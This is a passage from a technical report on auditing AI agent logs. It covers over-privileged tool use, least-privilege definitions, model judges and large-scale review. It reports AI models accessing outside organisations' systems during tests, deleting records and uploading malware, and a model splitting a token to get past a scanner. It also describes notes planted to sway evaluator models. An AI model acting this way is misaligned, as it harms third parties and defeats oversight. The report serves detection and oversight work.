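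Training that directly targeted privilege use worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of good behaviour, then rewarded them in simulated tasks. Before small adjustments for length and efficiency, the reward was 1 for finishing with narrow tools alone, 0.3 for trying every narrow tool without finishing the task that way, and −1 for using a broad tool too early. Other runs, such as giving up without escalating, earned 0.1. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

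As in the benchmark, the narrow tools in the training tasks fail once and then work. The model may partly have learned that a second attempt always succeeds, which would be a bad assumption for an agent that makes payments. Even after training, it was over-privileged more than twice as often as GPT-5.2 without this training, so detection is still needed.

### When the broader option is easier

Agents also choose too much power when nothing has failed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested ten models on skills, which are reusable written instructions that describe a kind of task, its usual tools and its limits. They gave every skill and tool one of five privilege levels:

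| Level | What it allows | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observing metadata, such as the number of unread emails | Yes |
| 1 | Reading the content of particular items | Yes |
| 2 | Local changes | Yes |
| 3 | A single committed action, such as sending a message | No |
| 4 | Bulk or administrative operations | No |

This scale is a useful starting point for labelling an agent's own tools. For example, find_order would be at level 1, issue_refund at level 3 and admin_refund at level 4.

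The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. In one part, the model chooses among 20 skills for a request. In the other, it receives a skill with its full written limits and chooses tools from the whole collection. The model never sees the privilege levels or an instruction to use the least privilege.

| | Choosing a skill | Choosing tools under a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 600 | 1,543 |
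| Fail rate, all requests | 35.5–52.7% | 45.2–66.6% |
| Fail rate, clear requests | 3.3–16.7% | 4.5–50.9% |
| Fail rate, wording that suggests a broader scope | 75.3–87.3% | – |
| Fail rate, broader tool needs fewer arguments | – | 75.0–97.8% |
| Fail rate, request near the skill's limit | – | 71.1–96.0% |

The ranges run from the best model to the worst. Broad tools are often easier to use. In the email tests, the tool that counts the messages in one folder needs the folder and the account as arguments, while the tool that summarises the whole inbox needs none.

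The results for skills are stronger evidence of over-privilege than those for tools, because the researchers compared privilege levels only for skills. For tools, they counted any choice outside the minimal set as over-privileged, whatever its level, so an agent that added a harmless lookup would fail. Subset matching has the same problem. In online shopping, no model matched the reference exactly on more than 2.2% of requests, which may mean the references were too narrow. The fail rates also include cases where the model gave no usable answer, which made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures in choosing tools.

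FORTIS and ToolPrivBench report very different results for strong models. GPT-5.2 almost never started with a broad tool in ToolPrivBench, while the newer GPT-5.5 failed on about half of the skill choices in FORTIS. The benchmarks differ in their models and tasks, and also in how they present the tools. Yang and colleagues kept their descriptions neutral and balanced, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately made broad options convenient. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate from either benchmark will hold for their own agent.

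Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should enforce limits, because models often treat written limits as advice. A reviewer therefore cannot take a limit in the agent's instructions as evidence that the agent kept to it.

### Working out the minimum

The formal account by Ji and colleagues doesn't need privilege levels. Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request $q$, including the arguments of each call and any messages between agents. An agent has escalated if it takes any action $\tau$ for which

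$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

For the refund agent, $T_q$ contains find_order and check_policy for this order, and issue_refund for the correct amount. The definition catches run C, as well as a refund on the wrong order or for too much money, which a ranking of tools would miss. But it is so strict that an agent that looked up an unrelated delivery date would count as having escalated, although most people would call that lookup redundant.

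The bigger difficulty is that $T_q$ comes from an oracle, an imaginary judge who always knows the minimum. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum often isn't known in advance, so their system, SEAgent, relies on labels and rules instead. They also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, which the ToolPrivBench results contradict. SEAgent allows any action that matches none of its rules, so it would catch run C only if a developer had written a rule for that case.

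In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum set of permissions rather than of actions. Their program reads a service's documentation to find which tool functions each OAuth scope allows. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, with one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best combination, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

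MiniScope instead solves an optimisation problem. It sets $x_v$ to 1 if it selects scope $v$ and to 0 otherwise, and then finds

$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v,$$

on the condition that the selected scopes allow every planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it allows. Suppose the refund agent's company offers three scopes:

| Scope | Functions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | find_order, check_policy | 2 |
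| Refund one order | issue_refund | 1 |
| Administrator | All four tools | 4 |

For run A, the first two scopes suffice at a total cost of 3, so an agent holding the administrator scope would have more access than it needed. Run C calls admin_refund, which only the administrator scope allows. MiniScope finds the narrowest permissions for the calls an agent wants to make, but doesn't determine whether the agent needs to make them. The user decides that, and can allow the extra scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it.

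An evaluator can use the same calculation after a run, comparing the permissions the agent held with the smallest set that covers its calls. This should be more reliable than asking a language model for the minimum, since proprietary models found the best set in only 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. Zhu and colleagues also used their solver to show that six real connectors between AI assistants and other services had more permission than they needed.

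Counting functions is a crude measure of power, however. MiniScope ranks reading public calendar events the same as reading the user's own events, because both scopes allow the same functions, even though the user's own events are clearly more private. There may also be no single narrowest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where either of two permissions is enough and neither contains the other. For example, an agent might be able to confirm a refund by reading one customer's entire file or by reading every customer's latest payment. Which is narrower depends on what the company most wants to protect, so a detector with a single ranking would have to choose arbitrarily.

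### Faults that no single call shows

A combination of calls can be impermissible even when each call is permissible on its own. Suppose the refund agent may update a customer's bank details and issue refunds. If a caller asks for both in one session, the agent could send the money to a thief without making a forbidden call.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this by including combinations in the definition of scope:

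$$S = (R, A, D, X).$$

Here $R$ is the set of permitted resources, $A$ the permitted types of action, $D$ the permitted classes of data and $X$ the pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. For the refund agent, $X$ would contain the pair "change bank details" and "issue refund". When one agent delegates work to another, the combined scope permits only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit (for resources, $R_1 \cap R_2$) and forbids every pair that either scope forbids ($X_1 \cup X_2$). A subagent can then never have more freedom than the agent that called it. Simple pairs ignore order, which often matters. Changing bank details after a refund has arrived is harmless, so a useful rule would forbid only changing them before the refund is issued. The paper's software supports such ordered sequences.

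Agents can also combine their permissions. If one agent can read confidential files and another can send email, together they could leak a file, although neither could do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) looks for such combinations in a system's design before the system runs. Trajectories are still needed to find out which of the possible combinations the agents used.

SEAgent looks for combinations during a run by building a graph of how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is private, and whether that output is trustworthy. One rule blocks a sensitive write if information from an unverified outside source has already reached the agent. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from flowing into an email.

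Such rules need tuning for each job. If customers request refunds by email, every ordinary refund follows a message from an unverified source, so the first rule would block them all. SEAgent can ask a person instead of blocking, but asking about every refund would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Ji and colleagues also found that the graph can't grow indefinitely, because it would connect a web search in one request to an unrelated task in the next and raise a false alarm.

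An agent can also have excess privilege because it keeps access after the task that required it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between having authority for each action and having the least privilege over the agent's whole time in operation. A manager might approve administrator access for one difficult refund, and the agent might still have it 20 orders later. Each later use would pass a check of current permissions. To detect this, a log must show when the access began, which task it was for and when that task ended.

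### Unauthorised access during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search of the transcripts had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

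In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Although the instructions didn't say which systems were in scope, the models went far beyond anything such an exercise could reasonably involve. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and another downloaded and deleted real users' records.

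At least two of the incidents fit the pattern in ToolPrivBench, where failure is linked to escalation. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, mostly against the intended target, before it found and attacked a real company with a similar name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the testing software prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times and also ended up in an outside system. A few incidents can't establish a cause, but they suggest that reviewers should look closely at long runs in which the permitted route has stopped working.

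The transcripts also show an agent assuming that it was authorised to access a system because it was able to. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's site and the names nearly matched. When Anthropic paused copies of the run and asked whether the model had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that it had not been given any.

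Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with small changes:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining activity after the notice was reading rather than attempts to change anything. Explicit limits greatly changed this model's behaviour, but further proof that the company was real had almost no effect. A clear statement of scope therefore helps prevent such incidents as well as detect them. But its effect can fade. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

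In another incident, an agent also had technical access to do things it was not authorised to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. A detector that only checked whether the agent was allowed online would have missed these actions.

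An agent's own explanation is weak evidence that it had permission. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when separate copies of the model saw the same tool results one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because of what the models said they believed. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

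The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it had only the instructions, calls and results. But a monitor without the reasoning can miss problems. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor caught the problem only through the model's own remarks about the harm. Reviewers could run the check both with and without the reasoning and investigate a session if either version flags it. For run C, the agent's note that the refund tool had timed out explains why it turned to admin_refund, but only a record of the manager's approval could show that it was allowed to.

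## How well can a language model judge a path?

How developers set up a model judge affects its verdict, as does the capability of the underlying model. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge can change the result, as it did with Anthropic's monitor.

### Setting up a judge

Developers first have to choose what the judge reads. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of presenting the runs of web-browsing agents. One existing judge reads the agent's thoughts and actions and sees the last page. Another reads a language model's summaries of what changed from page to page. The paper's own judge is simpler. It reads the goal and each step's web address, action and reasoning, along with either a screenshot of the last page or its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's contents and controls.

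The simpler judge answers four questions about the whole run: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have had side effects, how close to optimal it was, and whether it looped without progress. The judge writes out its reasoning with the answers, so a person can check how it reached them.

A judge can instead assess one step at a time. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, a model scores each step from 1 to 5 on criteria such as sound reasoning, and a step fails if any score is too low. By default, one failed step fails the whole run, so longer runs are more likely to be failed wrongly. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each sound step, it would fail a sound 40-step run 55% of the time. The framework therefore also lets developers fail a run only when the share of failed steps exceeds a limit.

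The judge also needs a standard, either a reference answer or a rubric like the one for the refund agent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured how reference answers affect the accuracy of 14 decision models, which, like Jev, answer fixed questions without writing out their reasoning. Without references, the models scored 67% to 85% on JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct answer from two. With a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6, 11 of them reached 90% to 93%, about as good as the best reasoning models. But on RewardBench 2, which includes tasks without a single checkable answer, references made the four strongest models less accurate. For the refund agent, a reference for the correct amount should help, but a reference for the path would bring back the rigidity of exact matching.

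### Model judges against experts

To test judges, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models. The 351 tasks included online shopping, posting on forums and updating work schedules. Six experts who research web agents labelled the runs for success, side effects and repetition, and discussed the doubtful cases. A second expert relabelled one agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time. That agent succeeded on about 42% of those tasks, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.78. The researchers give no agreement figure for side effects or repetition.

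They then ran 12 judges on the 1,106 test trajectories. This table shows how well some of them recognised successful runs, compared with the hand-written rules that the benchmarks normally use:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, page outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |
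| Llama 3.3, summaries of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge had an overall precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed had failed. The rules rejected 44% of the successful runs. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city. It gave the right answer in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park".

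These errors also affect comparisons between agents:

| Agent | Success rate, experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The judge overestimated every agent's success rate but ranked the agents in the same order as the experts, whereas the rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. The judge added 9 points to Qwen2.5-VL's success rate and only 4 to GPT-4o's, which reduced GPT-4o's lead from 9 points to less than 4.

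### Loops and side effects

Judges are much better at recognising loops than side effects. Lù and colleagues varied what one small judge, GPT-4o mini, could see of the last page and measured its F1 on each label:

| Last page shown as | Success | Repetition | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and screenshot | 71% | 28% | 11% |
| Screenshot only | 71% | 31% | 11% |
| Outline only | 72% | 58% | 13% |
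| Not shown | 67% | 67% | 13% |

The judge detected repetition best when it wasn't given the page. The evidence for a loop is in the list of actions, and the page was probably a distraction.

A useful comparison is a judge that flags every run. If a share $p$ of runs has the fault, that judge has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The published recall figures imply that 584 of the 1,106 test runs contained repetition and 72 had side effects. Flagging every run would therefore give an F1 score of 69% on repetition and 12% on side effects. GPT-4o mini did no better on repetition and about the same on side effects.

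Larger judges in the same study reached 75% to 88% on repetition but only 13% to 21% on side effects. Given the page outline, GPT-4o found 66 of the 72 runs with side effects, but it flagged about 860 runs in total, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

In November 2026, Subramanian reused 292 of these trajectories to test newer judges: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. They scored 84% to 90% on looping and 27% to 34% on side effects. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the samples, the models and the text given to the judges all differ. The best 2025 judge had already reached 88% on repetition, so there is little sign of progress there. The scores on side effects look better than before, but only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, so a few different verdicts would change the result a lot.

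The newer judges were also stricter about success. Their precision was between 77% and 89%, well above the 2025 ceiling, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. Part of this strictness comes from the cutoff, since each judge gave a probability of success and a run passed at 50% or more. Kev-4B, a small decision model, had the highest F1 at that cutoff, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 88%. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's cutoff until its precision reached about 82%, its recall fell to 29%. At about the same precision, GPT-5.6 with reasoning had a recall of 65%. Developers should choose the cutoff according to which mistake is worse. If an agent learns from the runs a judge approves, the judge needs high precision, because the agent will copy any failures it approves by mistake.

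Side effects are probably harder to judge because the log doesn't contain all the evidence. A judge can find a loop by comparing steps, but to find a side effect it needs evidence of what an action changed and whether the user would have minded, and the only page these judges were given was the last one. The question's wording, actions that "could lead to" side effects, is also vague enough to cover almost any unnecessary click.

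Run C's misuse of administrator powers resembles a side effect more than a loop. A judge asked only a general question about side effects may well miss it, or flag it along with hundreds of harmless runs. The judge would be more likely to single out Run C if it also had the tools' privilege levels and the record of approvals, and were asked specifically whether anyone had approved admin_refund.

### Finding the faulty step

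A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know where it made errors. Deshpande and colleagues tested whether language models can find these errors in TRAIL, their set of labelled traces. They gave eight models each full trace and asked for the category and location of every error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% for getting both right on question-answering traces and 5.0% on coding traces, or 11% combined.

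Length was a large part of the problem. Scores fell as the traces grew longer. The coding traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, measured in GPT-4.1 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't take in enough text to complete that half of the test. Nearly every model also scored zero at detecting context-handling failures, in which the agent loses track of earlier information or instructions.

Newer models haven't solved this by themselves. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* tested GPT-5.4 first on whole traces and then inside a framework that judges each step separately and adds a few questions about the whole run:

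| GPT-5.4 as judge | Error categories (F1) | Right location | Right location and category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, whole trace | 43% | 29% | 15% |
| Question answering, framework | 55% | 82% | 62% |
| Coding, whole trace | 50% | 7% | 1% |
| Coding, framework | 70% | 86% | 64% |

A judge reading the whole trace often identified the kinds of error it contained but not their locations. The framework's figures need some caution because Deepchecks, which developed it, ran the test, and TRAIL's labels have the faults described earlier. The location scores are also percentages of the errors the judge reported, so a judge could miss many errors and still score well. Even so, these problems alone can't easily explain a rise from 7% to 86% with the same model.

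Judging steps separately has its own blind spot. In one trace, an agent had to find two numbers from a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. Annotators had marked four errors:

| Error | Whole-run questions | Step-by-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing relevant | Found | Missed |
| Repeated calls after errors | Found | Missed |
| Malformed arguments in a tool call | Missed | Found |
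| Invented answer | Found | Found |

A step-by-step judge would probably have similar trouble with run B's second find_order call, because the call is valid on its own. The judge can recognize it as a repeat only if it also sees the first call.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by question instead of by step. Separate judges, mostly running on Claude Sonnet 4, assess the quality of the agent's plan, whether it followed the plan, its choice of tools, its tool calls, its logical consistency and its efficiency. Each judge receives a description of how the agent works and one or two examples. The researchers also removed repeated messages from the traces so they would fit.

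On 59 question-answering traces from TRAIL, these judges together caught 267 of 281 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). TRAIL's original single judge caught 154 and located 138 when it had a description of how the agent was built, but located only 87 without one. Among the specialised judges, the tool-calling judge caught 97% of the errors assigned to it but located only 41%.

The 95% figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the judges raised. Jia and colleagues report a precision for each judge, from 37% to 88%, but these numbers match a calculation that uses only the 281 known errors. A "false positive" here is a real error that a different judge was meant to catch. A judge that also flagged every correct step would get the same precision. The comparison with the single judge has a similar weakness, because six judges have six chances to mention any given error.

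### How judges go wrong

The most serious weakness is that judges tend to trust the agent's own account. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

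Judges also miss details of the task. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. In another case, an agent found the driving time a user wanted, then reported the task as impossible. The judge saw that the driving time was on the screen but overlooked the agent's last action.

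A judge's written reasons can be just as unreliable. In the trace with the invented numbers, the step-by-step judge gave the final answer a poor score of 2 out of 5. But it also wrote that the agent had "complied fully" with the requirements and answered correctly, so a reviewer who read only the reasons would have approved the run.

Long inputs make these mistakes more likely. Subramanian tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about long documents. Jev and another leading decision model were 10 to 12 points less accurate than GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's accuracy held up fairly well to about 64,000 tokens, but that is only a tenth of the average length of TRAIL's coding traces.

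A judge can easily miss wrong arguments in a tool call because the surrounding text looks normal, a weakness *BabelJudge* (2026) calls argument blindness. The paper also lists failing to notice calls to tools that don't exist and preferring longer trajectories even when the extra steps add nothing. The researchers test for these weaknesses by damaging a good trajectory in a known way and checking whether the judge prefers the original, regardless of which version it reads first.

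A developer could do the same with run A by changing the order number in issue_refund and giving the judge both versions. Mohammadi recommends reporting the share of damaged runs the judge flags minus the share of original runs it flags. A judge that flags both equally often, as the one that saw only the final reply did, scores 0.

Fluent or elaborate writing can also sway a verdict. In Subramanian's comparisons of single answers, the generative judges, which can write text, were roughly 9 to 19 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. For Jev the gap was 13 points, and it disappeared when Jev had a reference to compare the answers with. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer changed about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts, even for Opus 5.5 with reasoning. These tests didn't use trajectories, but an agent's confident explanation of a bad step could easily have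 the same effect.

A trajectory can contain text written to sway the judge. When Subramanian gave judges wrong answers with an added note to the evaluator, the note overturned at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts of the four main generative judges, but 49% for one decision model and 77% for a small generative model. An agent that reads web pages or customers' emails will copy their text into its log, so anyone who can write text the agent reads can try this on its judge.

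### Judges that can inspect the environment

One way to avoid relying on the agent's account is to let the judge check the facts. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it with tools.

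| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | Not tested |

Tools raised both judges' scores by about 13 points. The gain was largest for slide presentations, where GPT-5-mini went from 45% to 76%, and only about two points for databases. The paper's conclusion that judges with tools beat the best judges without them holds for DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for GPT-5-mini, which even with tools scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them. Allowing more rounds of tool use raised scores, but more reasoning didn't reliably do so. GPT-5-mini did best at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with and without extended reasoning.

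A judge that could read the refund agent's payment records could find out whether run B's first request had gone through. With access to the approvals, it could also determine whether run C's use of admin_refund was authorised. The judge should have read-only access, or work on a copy, so that it can't change what it is checking. Like a human reviewer, it should assess each call using only the log up to that point before looking up what happened, to avoid hindsight.

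### Consistency and accuracy

A judge that gives the same verdict every time is not necessarily right. Jia and colleagues ran each of their judges five times on the test traces. They measured how well the runs agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on which 1 means perfect agreement. They also compared the judges' scores with a person's on a three-level scale:

| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Same score as the person |
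|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.93 | 36% |
| Tool selection | 0.91 | 87% |
| Tool calling | 0.88 | 73% |
| Plan adherence | 0.83 | 86% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 88% |
| Plan quality | 0.63 | 70% |

The efficiency judge was the most consistent and the least accurate. Jia and colleagues suspect that its scores were too low because it also penalized errors unrelated to efficiency. Its scores were still within one point of the person's 95% of the time on the original four-level scale, so it may be good enough for ranking runs. A developer who used the scores to decide which runs were acceptable would reject too many. This matters for detecting redundant calls, because the efficiency judge is the one that covers them.

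Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict, as ADK does, reduces only random mistakes. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of five verdicts will be wrong about 16% of the time. If it makes the same mistake on every run, because it misreads the rubric or accepts the agent's account as true, taking five verdicts doesn't help.

A judge's accuracy on one agent can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The efficiency judge matched human scores 88% of the time on 17 runs of a data-analysis agent made by Snowflake, the company where most of the researchers work, compared with 36% on the TRAIL traces. However, 17 runs is a small sample, and the judge had new instructions for the Snowflake agent.

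*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains mathematically why developers can't in general measure a judge's error rates on one agent and apply them to another. The rates can depend on the trajectories the judge reads. For example, a judge that is less accurate on long logs will make more mistakes if a new version of the agent takes more steps. Those mistakes could hide an improvement if the new version also fails less often. A company that changes its refund agent's model or tools should therefore have people label a fresh sample of runs before it relies on the judge again.

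## How can review cover very large numbers of sessions?

Even a developer with a good judge will usually have far more sessions than anyone can check carefully. Suppose the refund agent handles a million sessions a year. At three minutes each, one person would need about 26 years of full-time work to read them all. Companies therefore review in stages, running quick checks on every session to choose which ones to examine more slowly and carefully.

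### Why reading does not scale

Many sessions are long. Anthropic reports that each run in the cybersecurity incidents described earlier involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The total volume is also large. Zheng and Yang estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre with a million fully used H100 chips would process about 102 billion tokens a second, mostly because each request resends the conversation so far. Storing these tokens uncompressed would take about 35 petabytes (35 million gigabytes) a day. Much of that is repetition, and a standard compression program shrank the researchers' own records 20-fold.

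Serious faults can be extremely rare. In its July review, Anthropic found that agents had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

Agents and tools also change, sometimes without developers knowing, so last month's review may be a poor guide to this month's sessions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the provider Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version without changing the service's name. A log that recorded only the name would mix sessions from the two versions.

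### The stages of review

| Stage | What it does | Cost per session | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common log format | Puts records from different systems into the same fields | Very low once built | Anything the agent's software never recorded |
| Rules and queries | Find exact patterns, such as admin_refund without an approval | Almost nothing | Faults nobody has described, and reworded versions of known ones |
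| Clustering | Groups similar steps, so people can see what agents commonly do | Low | Rare faults that look like ordinary steps |
| Cheap classifiers | Answer one fixed question about each step or session | Medium | Faults outside the question |
| Model judges | Apply a rubric to the whole session | High | Faults the log doesn't show, and those the agent explains away |
| Human readers | Settle doubtful cases and notice new kinds of fault | Very high | Anything the earlier stages didn't pass on |

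A strict sequence of stages can miss faults because a session that an early stage rejects never reaches the later ones. Suppose two independent checks each catch 80% of faults. If only sessions flagged by both go to a person, that person sees 64% of the faults. If a flag from either is enough, the person sees 96%, along with nearly all the false alarms from both. It therefore makes sense to select sessions for review in several ways and filter more strictly later. For the refund agent, a session could go to the model judge if it broke a rule, followed an unusual sequence of steps or was picked at random.

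### Formats and queries

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It divides log analysis into recording logs, structuring them and mining them for findings, and compares recording methods by where, what and how they record. The kinds of information it looks for include permissions, and run C is so hard to judge because its log lacks them.

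Converting logs to a common format can hide differences in meaning. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure may not be equivalent. For example, two payment systems might both record "success", one when the bank has paid and the other when the request joins a queue. A single rule about duplicate payments would then be right for only one of them.

Many useful queries depend on the order of events. To find run B's fault, a reviewer has to search for sessions where a payment timed out and another payment followed with no find_order in between. Ordinary databases can run such queries, but often awkwardly. Zheng and Yang propose TrajectoryDB, a database for trajectories that would combine searches for ordered patterns with a language model's judgements. So far it is a design rather than a working system. It is meant to choose the most efficient order for the checks, for example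 by filtering on cost or timing before calling a model. It would also store each model's verdict with the evidence, the judge and the criterion behind it, so that later reviews could reuse the verdict, or discard it if any of those had changed.

Exact rules are easy to evade. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its task. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token (a kind of password). The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when its program ran, so the token never appeared in one piece. It also wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole trajectory could have noticed.

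### Clustering steps

Queries find what a reviewer already suspects. To discover other patterns cheaply, Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system that clusters the individual steps of trajectories. It first gives every step an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the steps into groups, and a language model names each group after reading a small sample. New steps join the nearest group. A coding agent can improve the result by splitting groups, merging near-duplicates or defining some groups in other ways:

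| Method of sorting steps | Cost per step | After a change to the categories | Steps covered | What defines a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap to redo | All | Closeness to other steps |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap to redo | Some | Exact wording |
| Decision model such as Jev | Medium | The model must run again | All | A written definition |
| General language model | High | The model must run again | All | A written definition |

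For the refund agent, clustering might produce groups for looking up orders, checking the policy and responding to timeouts. Counting which group follows which gives a diagram much like the automata described earlier. If administrator refunds followed timeouts in 3,000 sessions, that path would stand out, and a reviewer could search the full text of those sessions for the reason. If this happened in only four sessions, the steps would probably end up in a large group of ordinary refunds because the wording is so similar, which is why clustering is much better at finding common waste than rare misuse.

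Dar acknowledges that long texts are hard to cluster. A step may contain a large block of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest, and the algorithm's settings are hard to choose. The decision-model method is still experimental, and Taxi still needs extra work to handle multi-agent systems.

Once a team understands a fault, it can save the query as a check that fails if the fault returns. Huo and colleagues found that developers usually skip this step.

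### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose 0.1% of the refund agent's million sessions contain a serious fault. A detector has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of sound sessions, which sounds accurate. It catches 950 of the 1,000 faulty sessions, but it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 sound ones. Of its 20,930 flags, only 4.5% are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is faulty, and the detector has recall $r$ and a false-positive rate $f$ (the share of sound sessions it flags), then

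$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When faults are rare, precision depends mostly on how often the detector flags sound sessions. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 32%.

A second stage can do much of that work. Suppose a model judge reads only the flagged sessions, passes on 90% of the real faults and wrongly passes 5% of the false alarms:

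| | Faulty sessions | Sound sessions | Total | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 | 4.5% |
| Passed on by the judge | 855 | 999 | 1,854 | 46% |

Nearly half of the sessions that reach a person are now faulty. At half an hour per session, human review takes about 930 hours instead of 10,500. However, another 95 faults go undetected, which lowers overall recall to 85.5%.

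Staging also saves money on the judge. Kapoor and colleagues list GPT-5's price in September 2025 as $1.25 per million tokens read. If each session had 100,000 tokens, reading all million sessions once at that price would cost $125,000, not counting the tokens the judge writes. Reading only the flagged sessions would cost about $2,600.

The calculation assumes that the judge is at least as accurate on the detector's false alarms as on other sound sessions. That is optimistic, because whatever misled the detector may also mislead the judge. If the judge wrongly sent 30% of the false alarms on to people instead of 5%, people would receive 6,849 sessions, of which 12% would be faulty. Stages that use different evidence are less likely to share mistakes. For example, a judge that can look up the payment records should correct more of the detector's mistakes than a second model reading the same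 log.

### Auditing the sessions nobody flagged

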